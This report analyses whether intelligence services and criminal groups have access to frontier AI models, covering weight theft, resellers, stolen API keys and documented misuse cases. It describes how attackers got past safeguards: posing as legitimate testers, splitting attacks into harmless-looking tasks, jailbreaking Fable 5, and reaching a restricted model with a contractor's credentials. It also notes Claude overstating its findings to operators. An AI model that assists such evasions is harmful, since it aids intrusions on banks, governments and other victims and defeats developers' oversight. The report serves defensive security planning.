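# Whether States and Criminal Groups Already Have Frontier AI Models, and How to Plan Security When Nobody Is Sure

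## What it means for a state or a criminal group to have a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of ability at a given date. A few companies build nearly all of them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, with several Chinese companies some months behind. In 2026 one of these models turned out to be so good at finding serious flaws in software that its developer offered it only to selected organisations. Such a model might be able to find a way into the systems of a bank, a hospital network or a government department, so the people who plan security there need to know whether the intelligence services and criminal groups that attack them have one too. They usually cannot find out, and have to decide how to spend the security budget without knowing.

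Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and only eleven partner organisations and a little over 40 others would get access to it. Many of the flaws were zero-days, meaning they were unknown to the people who could fix them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model in the evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and woke up to a complete exploit (the code that turns a flaw into an attack). Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview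 did so 181 times.

These are a developer's claims about its own product, and outsiders could not inspect most of the flaws because over 99% were still unfixed. Two outside assessments are consistent with them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a step up over earlier frontier models, with significant gains in simulated multi-step attacks. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in writing exploits. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its vetting.

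### Use, possession and equivalent capability

"Do they have it?" can mean several things, and a planner who does not separate them will draw the wrong comfort from the evidence.

*Use* means sending requests to a model that runs on servers its developer or a cloud company controls, with or without permission. A fraudster with a paid subscription and a spy with an engineer's stolen password both have use of the model. *Possession* means holding a copy of the weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, so that the model runs where the developer can't monitor it. *Equivalent capability* means having a different model that does the task in question about as well. For a group that wants to break into routers, that means a model that is good at breaking into routers, even if it is worse at unrelated tasks.

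| | Use | Possession | Equivalent capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Answers, for as long as the account works, and usually the developer's upgrades too | The model itself, for good, frozen at the ability it had when copied | Comparable results on the task that matters, perhaps worse ones elsewhere |
| What it costs | The listed price (for Mythos Preview, $25 per million tokens in and $125 per million out) and the trouble of getting an account | A successful theft, then chips to run the model | Chips alone, if someone has published the weights; often hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model from scratch |
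| Whether safeguards still bind | Yes, unless a jailbreak (a prompt that makes them fail) gets past them | No; the holder can strip them out | Only if the attacker leaves them in, or reaches the model through someone else's service |
| Whether the developer can see it or cut it off | Yes, if it recognises the user for what they are | No | No; the restricted model's developer plays no part |
| What trace it leaves | Account, payment and request records on the provider's servers | Signs of the break-in, if anyone finds them; little afterwards | One download among many, or the chip purchases of a large training project |

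The three can look identical to the victim, because an exploit works the same whichever model wrote it. They differ in how long the danger lasts and what anyone can do about it. Anthropic can close an account the same day, but it can do nothing about a stolen copy. The owners of vulnerable systems then have to fix them faster than the thief finds ways in.

The evidence also differs. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding concerns possession, and does not show whether a ransomware gang is now logged in to a frontier model or whether a foreign ministry's hackers have downloaded a model nearly as good.

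Safeguards do not restrict every user equally. Under the October 2026 arrangement, Anthropic gives vetted professionals access with fewer automatic blocks, so hijacking one of their accounts is worth more to an attacker than hijacking an ordinary one.

Safeguards also affect which models are equivalent for an attacker, who compares an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) stripped of its safeguards with a closed model that has them switched on. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how close that comparison can be. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page published with the weights in July 2026, reports that the model scores 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scores 43.5 without tools, against 53.3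 for Fable 5. Neither test measures the ability to write exploits, so the scores do not show that Kimi K3 would be as useful to an attacker as Mythos Preview.

A footnote on the same page reports that one of Moonshot's in-house coding tests includes some security tasks, and that Fable 5 either refused or fell back from its normal operation on 14 of the test's 80 tasks. Ten of the 80 set off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity guard. Ordinary users therefore cannot use some of the closed models' ability, and a somewhat weaker model that never refuses may be just as useful to an attacker. The Five Eyes governments (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) evidently expect the gap to close anyway. In June 2026 they warned that models specialised for cyberattack were only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models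 specialized for cyber attacks*).

### What weights are and what it takes to run them

A language model is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of other numbers set during training, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a piece of a word; three English words make about four tokens). The numbers set during training are called weights, and they are the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and the computing power to run the model.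 Many employees have to know the architecture, it is small enough to memorise, and a skilled thief might work it out from the weights.

Closed developers do not publish the size of their best models, so Kimi K3 is used as a stand-in here and below. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and the weights took up 1,560.94 gigabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them. They fit on one ordinary hard disk and would take about three and a half hours to move over a connection of one gigabit per second.

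Once a copy of a model is out, nobody can take it back. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers publish weights on purpose, a hosting site can later remove the file, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. If the weights were stolen, the developer may not even know whom to ask to delete them. It also can't reset a model the way it would reset a stolen password. It can train a better one, but the old one will work as well as it did before. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

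A state or criminal group that has a model's file also needs specialised chips with enough fast memory to hold the whole model. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a widely used program for running models, puts the minimum for Kimi K3 at eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which can barely hold it, or sixteen of the slightly older B200. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, a 2022 design that the guide does not recommend, spread over four machines at a total rent of $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Running it continuously for a month at that rate would cost about $46,000. Power is no great obstacle at this scale either. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 32 chips need roughly 22 kilowatts before cooling, which any commercial data centre can supply.

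Engineers are the scarcer input. The vLLM team had to redesign how its software stores intermediate results and write new low-level code for several parts of the model before the model ran efficiently. Moonshot AI helped by publishing some of that code. Anyone who steals a closed model gets no such help and has to write the serving software or steal that too. Hyperstack's bill is therefore best read as the minimum cost of having a model, and as a fair estimate only if the model was released openly.

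One such installation could probably search an important piece of software for flaws within days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview against OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash the machine remotely, plus several dozen lesser flaws. If their accounting followed Anthropic's price list, $20,000 would pay for at most 160 million tokens of output. The vLLM team measured Kimi K3 at up to 370 tokens a second for a single user on sixteen recent chips. At that speed, 160 million tokens take about five days, or less if the machine handles many requests at once. This estimate is rough, and a stolen model might be several times bigger or slower. Even so, a criminal group could run such a search if it had the model file, a few competent engineers and the proceeds of one large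 ransom.

A large state can do much more with the same file. It can run a hundred copies at once and search the software of a whole country's banks and power companies in the time the gang spends on one product. On Hyperstack's set-up, that would take 3,200 chips, a modest share of one large data centre. The state can train the model further on exploits its own services have collected over decades. It owns the data centres, so no cloud company sees the customer or the workload. It also has people to use the results. RAND cites a remark by the then director of the FBI which implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, though that figure is only a loose guide. RAND also cites a US Defense Department cyber operations budget of at least $3.7 billion for 2020.

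### Who would want access, and who would hide it

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, from amateur efforts to the rare, top-priority operations of the most capable states. It classifies operations rather than organisations because even a great power's intelligence service does most of its work with ordinary means. Four kinds of actor are enough for discussing who has a frontier model.

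The top intelligence services have the most reasons to want a frontier model. They want zero-days for spying and sabotage, and to know what a rival's model would find in their own country's networks. They may also want help in building AI. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, places the greatest value on models that a company still keeps for internal use, if these speed up AI research enough for a lagging country to catch up. China is the obvious candidate. The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment calls it "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One (2026), but that is not evidence that China has stolen anything.

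These services would also be the best at hiding a stolen model. Exposure would do diplomatic damage, and Banerjee adds that the developer would tighten its security, so a thief might get only one chance. Selling the model's answers to the public would be unprofitable and would risk exposure, because a developer can train a model to respond distinctively to a secret phrase and so recognise it behind someone else's service. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public, so one would expect to hear nothing about a stolen model whether or not a theft took place.

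Less powerful states want many of the same things but have less money and fewer chips. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends around $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, which would easily cover renting chips but not training a frontier model. Such a state could in principle buy stolen weights, though Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build advanced AI would do so. He mentions prices above $100 million but doubts that the weights are worth that much, because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, a thief could not make money by offering the model to the public, and a buyer would learn little from the weights alone about how to build better models. The first reason is weaker for a model that finds zero-days, because a lead of a few months can account for all of its value. A poorer government might also buy the results instead of the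 model. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rates it as almost certain that companies selling intrusion tools will build AI into their products.

Organised crime is partly visible because gangs have to advertise to customers to make money. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to try to bypass the safeguards of available models and sell the resulting tools "as a service" to people who could not build them. Stealing weights suits gangs less. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies' defences can keep out crime syndicates but not skilled state hackers. A gang that obtained a copy might earn more by using it quietly than by reselling it, since each buyer could resell it too.

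Small groups include political hackers, hackers for hire, terrorists and lone disgruntled employees. Some of them would publish a model rather than hide that they have it. Banerjee gives the example, which he thinks very unlikely, of an activist who believes all models should be free and puts the weights online, giving every other actor the model at once. More commonly, these people want a quick result from a tool they do not have to maintain.

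The NCSC judged in 2025 that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term, and that nearly everyone else would adapt commercial and open models. It still looks right that states with their own data, money and specialists have an advantage. The NCSC's view that AI would mainly help skilled people find zero-days looks weaker now that Anthropic engineers without security training have used AI to get working exploits overnight. If skill matters less, access to a model becomes more important, and a small group with no data centre or spies can get that access most easily through an account with an AI provider.

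## Use through ordinary accounts, resellers and stolen keys

State-linked groups and criminals already use models from all three leading American developers. Most of the evidence comes from the developers, who monitor their own services for abuse and publish some of the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest recent collection and covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included apparent Russian spies, data thieves and a lone political hacker. They used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, roughly the small, medium and large versions of Anthropic's general-purpose model. Opus was the best model Anthropic sold to the public until the stronger Fable arrived in 2026, so these users could have had a publicly available frontier model before then and a somewhat weaker one afterwards. Anthropic does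 not specify which of the three models each cyberattack used.

### How banned users get in

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic allows use from China, and Anthropic also excludes Russia and Iran. To enforce such a rule, a developer has to infer who a user is from their network address, payment card, email address and requests. Users can fake or borrow all of these.

States and criminal groups can often get access to frontier models by opening an account under a false name and connecting through a VPN, a service that makes traffic appear to come from another country. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users who connected through VPNs and wrote their prompts in Chinese. One group probably belonged to a private company working for Chinese provincial governments. An Iranian operator who wrote malware with Claude spread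 the work over free accounts in 16 one-person organisations.

Resellers let customers use a model without opening their own accounts. A reseller collects hundreds or thousands of accounts, using false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys, and forwards each customer's request through whichever account still works. These services, also known as "transfer stations", sell to people in countries the developers exclude. The developer sees one account sending a mix of unrelated requests, and a ban removes only one of the reseller's many accounts. One such service that Anthropic found had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts behind a campaign of bulk querying to train a rival model, the traffic soon moved to a second pool of accounts.

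Espionage groups also build their own pools of accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that has previously targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia and that used software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another Chinese-linked group tried to automate signing up for premium accounts and cancelling them immediately.

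Some of the access on sale is fake. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that led to a different model, while its software stole the buyers' real Anthropic logins for resale. Estimates of criminal use based on advertisements will therefore include some buyers who never reached the model they paid for.

Legitimate intermediaries can also hide a user. Cloud companies and routing services offer models from several developers through one account, which puts a company between the developer and the user. Some business customers also have zero-data-retention arrangements, so the provider keeps no copy of their requests. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries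 where Anthropic does not sell. Some of them had ties to military institutes. The platform sent the scientists' traffic through American servers and used a zero-retention service that hid the content.

Stolen API keys give the best cover because the developer's records show the victim's name. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request so that the developer knows whom to bill, and anyone who holds it can use the model as that customer. Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and thieves search for them in bulk. One criminal in Anthropic's cases downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for credentials of all kinds. Thieves can resell a stolen key or use it themselves while the victim pays for the computing. By September 2026 the problem was prominent enough to lead a security consultancy's weekly briefing, S-RM's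 *Claude AI targeted by session hijacking malware* (2026). Hijacking a session gives the thief a login that is already open, which provides access much as a stolen key does.

### What spies and criminals did with the models

In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed a campaign in mid-September 2025 that it calls GTG-1002. According to Fortune (2025), the company had "high confidence" that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They aimed Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write programs and run commands, at about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful break-ins and includes no evidence for the attribution to China, so outsiders cannot check that attribution from the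 report.

The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out legitimate tests, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved each escalation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. These figures measure labour saved. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones, and a state with thousands of hackers might have managed the same break-ins without Claude, only more slowly. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

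By 2026 a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had automated more of the cycle. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It also considers its identification of the group consistent with reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments place in Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied mail from at least eight organisations, emptied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. It also had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite it until it went undetected. Microsoft provides some outside support for this account, having already described in July 2026 how the group reached hotel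 guests over the wifi.

Russian intelligence could probably have done much of that anyway. That is less clearly true of a group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, who probably worked from the city of Changsha. They targeted roughly fifty organisations and had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One search of network equipment firmware found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own test lab. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but names no government behind it. All of this work used models below the Mythos class. The group evidently did not need a restricted model to get started, though Mythos Preview would probably have given it many more working exploits, judging by Anthropic's Firefox comparison.

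Criminals did considerable damage with the same models. Anthropic suspects that several clusters of its users were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One affiliate broke into a software company and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The affiliates also found victims' AI keys during several break-ins, and used one for about three weeks to attack a French retail chain and other targets and to continue building an online shop for stolen card data.

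The smallest attacker on the list was a single French-speaking political hacker who worked entirely on stolen keys for a month in the spring of 2026. The hacker hid the requests among the key owners' own traffic. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which were mainly European political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers. One person with no subscription had roughly the same AI help as a state service, though without its other resources.

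In its May 2026 edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to study known flaws and test exploits for them. Google does not name the model, but it was presumably Gemini, since Google saw the prompts. A Chinese-linked group posed as a security expert and asked Gemini to look for flaws in routers. The criminals behind PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, needed only a small, cheap model. Their program uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to decide where to tap on the victim's screen. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), which covers Google's September edition, reports that attackers were also stealing access to paid AI services. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a growing move from simple prompting to systems of several autonomous agents.

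OpenAI's recent cases mostly involve propaganda and fraud. The two Chinese-speaking groups made comments and cartoons for social media, some of them blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills, and almost nobody responded. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that the company had banned Russian accounts promoting a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of scammers who posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. None of this needs a frontier model, but it confirms that people whom OpenAI would never knowingly serve can get access to ChatGPT.

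### Why no attack with Mythos is on record

Anthropic's September 2026 collection contains only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, which was bulk querying to train a rival model. This gives security planners some reason to think that attackers do not have the best models, but does not establish it.

At the start of the collection, Anthropic limits the finding to the published cases, which it chose as the most notable and novel. In the section on cyberattacks, it makes the broader claim that it found no malicious activity on either model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, and some customers must have tried to misuse it, so Anthropic presumably means that it found no serious operation. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu, for example, tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities for their own model and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. They then moved to Opus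 4.6 and another American developer's model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

Zhipu's retreat is good evidence that safeguards push people towards other models. Similarly, a bird flu researcher in an unsupported country used the old and weak Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5, because the filters on stronger models blocked the subject. An attacker who can succeed with Opus has little reason to try to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic also says that none of the cyberattacks it found depended on a technique new to defenders, which also helps to explain why Opus was enough.

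Mythos, by contrast, was not on sale to outsiders. For the first four of the nine months Anthropic had not announced it, and after that few organisations had access, so attackers had few accounts to hijack. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 did want a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It broke into an AI vendor's testing system, took its keys, and then attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and according to Anthropic, all of them failed.

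A developer can report only misuse that passes through its own servers and that it recognises. Misuse of Mythos could be especially hard to recognise, because vetted security professionals ask the model to find flaws and write exploits all day, and a spy in one of their accounts would make the same requests as the owner. The French-speaking hacker kept up a similar disguise for a month on ordinary keys. If any restricted customer has a zero-data-retention arrangement, that would hide still more. Anthropic's monitoring also misses some misuse of its ordinary models. The company began investigating a Kenyan propaganda campaign after a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian one in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators.

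Attackers also use several companies' models, so each developer sees only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes threat actors switching between AI models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI also reports that a Chinese strategy for online influence and harassment emphasises Chinese open-weight models run on local machines, where American developers cannot see how they are used. Google found a case that may not appear in any developer's records, in which criminals planning a mass attack had a zero-day for bypassing two-step login in a popular administration tool. Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It doubts that the model was Gemini and names no other.

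Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting that its most dangerous model is under control, which is a reason for some caution, though the company did publish failures. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian malware writer but was less consistent when the writer split the work into smaller pieces. A finding of no "misuse" also doesn't rule out unauthorized access. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a vendor earlier in 2026, which is compatible with Anthropic finding no attacks carried out with it.

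This evidence makes routine criminal use of Mythos through ordinary resellers unlikely, because such use would probably be easy to notice and resellers had no public product to buy. The finding is much weaker evidence about a careful intelligence service using one vetted customer's account. It is no evidence about whether the weights were stolen, because Anthropic could not see a stolen copy being used.

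### How long access lasts and what a ban ends

The following account of who has used what is based on the public cases. It is a minimum, because developers published only some of the cases they found.

| Actor | Models with documented use | How long access lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Major intelligence services and their contractors | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini | GTG-1002: unknown before detection, then up to ten days while Anthropic found and banned the accounts |
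| Less powerful states | Claude (Iran and Mali), probably Gemini (North Korea) | Not published |
| Organised crime | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and an unidentified model in Google's zero-day case | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| Small groups and individuals | Claude | A month on stolen keys for the political hacker; at least a month for the Changsha group |

In the known cases, access lasted for weeks, which is long enough to matter because a break-in can take only hours. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The true average duration is probably longer, because the table includes only cases that a developer caught. An attacker who stays hidden for a year does not appear in it until the year is over, if ever.

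An account's lifetime also understates how long its user has access. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026, the operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its scientists kept accessing Claude through zero-retention partners. Not every user will be this persistent, but a well-funded state service has strong reason to be, and a planner should assume that it can replace a lost account in days. Bans still hinder the attacker, because new accounts take money and effort, the operation may lose progress, and each sign-up is another chance to be noticed.

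A ban can cut off an account because every answer comes from the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse further requests. The attacker still keeps the exploits, stolen mail and any software the model wrote before the ban. For instance, a weapons team in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the team had already built simulation tools that worked offline.

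A case in Mali shows on a small scale what happens when a provider can't cut off access to a model. A consultant used a single Claude subscription to design a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. The system writes dossiers on phone users with AI models that run on local machines. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended the design work but didn't affect the system, which was already in place.

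## Access to restricted models through partners and contractors

Anthropic has never sold its Mythos model to the general public, so an ordinary account, bought or stolen, does not give access to it. Anyone who wants it has to go through an organisation that already has it or a company that helps Anthropic test and serve it. By June 2026 there were about two hundred such organisations, and a group of hobbyists had reportedly gained access through one of them on the day Anthropic announced the model.

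### Who can reach a restricted model

In a restricted release, the developer keeps the model on its own or a cloud company's servers and gives selected customers credentials to use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The launch partners named in April were the three big cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft); the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple; the network-equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Forty-odd other organisations that build or maintain software many others depend on also received access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

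Anthropic gave them the model for defensive work, such as searching their own and open-source code for flaws, probing compiled programs without the source code, and trying to break into their own systems. It also offered up to $100 million of free use across the programme, which would cover 5,000 searches at $20,000 each, the cost of the one that found the old OpenBSD flaw. An intruder's requests would therefore not stand out by topic or volume.

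Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme on 2 June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, put the number of firms with access early that month at about 200, which may include some that Anthropic had admitted but not yet connected. The number of people with access is much larger. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access at the first 40 or so companies, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. His figure was a guess, but a few dozen engineers at each company would be enough to reach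 it.

The partner list also leaves out several kinds of organisation that handle the model:

- Cloud companies host it. Partners could use Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic.
- Outside evaluators measure what it can do, often with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both a private evaluation company and the UK's AISI running models without the usual cyber safeguards.
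- Government agencies have it too. The US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reportedly had access by April, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, relays a US official's account of one such test.
- Contractors supply people to train and grade models. Some of them know how Anthropic names and stores its models even if they have no permission to use the restricted one.

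Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and the Glasswing members are moving to a level called Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is open to vetted security teams and, through a separate programme, to life scientists. An application process lets in many defenders Anthropic would not have thought to invite, but an intelligence service could now also apply through a front company and try to pass the vetting.

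Anthropic's records of what these customers do have gaps. In June Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through the cloud companies. But for Mythos 5.2, eligible security customers who already had a zero-data-retention arrangement can keep it until Anthropic finishes a system that scans requests inside the customer's own storage. If someone hijacked one of those accounts today, Anthropic would have little to search afterwards.

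### The group that got in on launch day

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg had one unnamed source, who supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live.

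One member of the group that accessed Claude Mythos without authorization worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group had that person's credentials but not the model's address. It guessed the address from details of Anthropic's past practice exposed in an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI systems, and used the credentials to gain access.

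If this account is right, Anthropic or its vendor was relying partly on unauthorized people not knowing the model's address. A contractor with permission to use Mythos would presumably have had the address already. A safer system checks at each request whether the user is allowed to use the model, so guessing the address isn't enough to get access.

The group had access for at least two weeks, from 7 April until Bloomberg's report, when it still had it. No end date is public. Bloomberg's source said the group got in on the day the model was announced, which Anthropic dates to 7 April. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, mistakenly puts both the model's debut and the break-in in February. Partners already had the model by 7 April, so an outsider could in principle have reached it earlier, but nobody has reported that.

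The access came to light because somebody talked to a journalist, and there is no public sign that Anthropic had noticed it first. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice, and The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes its use of the model as harmless. Filters that look for attacks would have had nothing to flag. To catch the group, Anthropic or the vendor would have had to notice that unauthorized people were using the account.

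Anthropic confirmed less than the headlines suggested. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the link to Mercor, the two weeks of use or the source's further claim that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The company does not appear to have published the investigation's findings, so its "no indication" statement dates from the first day or so, when investigators may not have looked very far.

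Many other outlets covered the story, but they relied on Bloomberg for the central facts, so the coverage amounts to one source. The live demonstration makes that source much more reliable than a typical anonymous tip. It is good evidence that the group had access in April, but weaker evidence of when the access began or what every member did with it.

Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum could get in, "it’s already been breached by China". Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asks why anyone should not assume the same of Russia, North Korea and Iran. The incident shows that restricting a model does not put it beyond a state's reach. A competent intelligence service can recruit a contractor or steal a contractor's password, and it would have made better use of two weeks with Mythos than the hobbyists did. But this group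 happened to have an insider among its members, and its success is not evidence that any state tried the same thing. A planner should raise the estimated chance of state access after April without treating it as certain.

### The June shutdown and the suspicion of Chinese access

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model that differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went on sale to everyone. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation with Fable 5 and pass certain requests, such as those about hacking, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A user who could defeat all of those safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5 without needing access through a partner. Nobody had found such a "universal" jailbreak before the launch, though AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

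Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to press accounts collected in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Amazon would not discuss the matter. According to one report, the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model, so Jassy may have been responding to that request.

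The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat.

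The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to fix their software.

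The next day, Albergotti (2026) cited one person familiar with the matter in the Semafor article *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear how the White House had learned of this, which organisation had gained access, or how. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

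The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) specifies Mythos 5, while Albergotti writes only of Mythos. Nolan writes that the Chinese-linked group used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. That would be a different event from gaining access to Mythos, because jailbreaking Fable 5 took only an ordinary account and some clever prompts, while someone who reached Mythos probably had a partner's or contractor's credentials. Semafor's article supports only the claim that one person said the government suspected access to Mythos.

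The suspicion is worth taking seriously because American intelligence agencies can learn things about Chinese operations that Anthropic cannot see, and they might keep quiet to protect a source. The April incident had also just shown that outsiders could gain access to a restricted model through partners and contractors.

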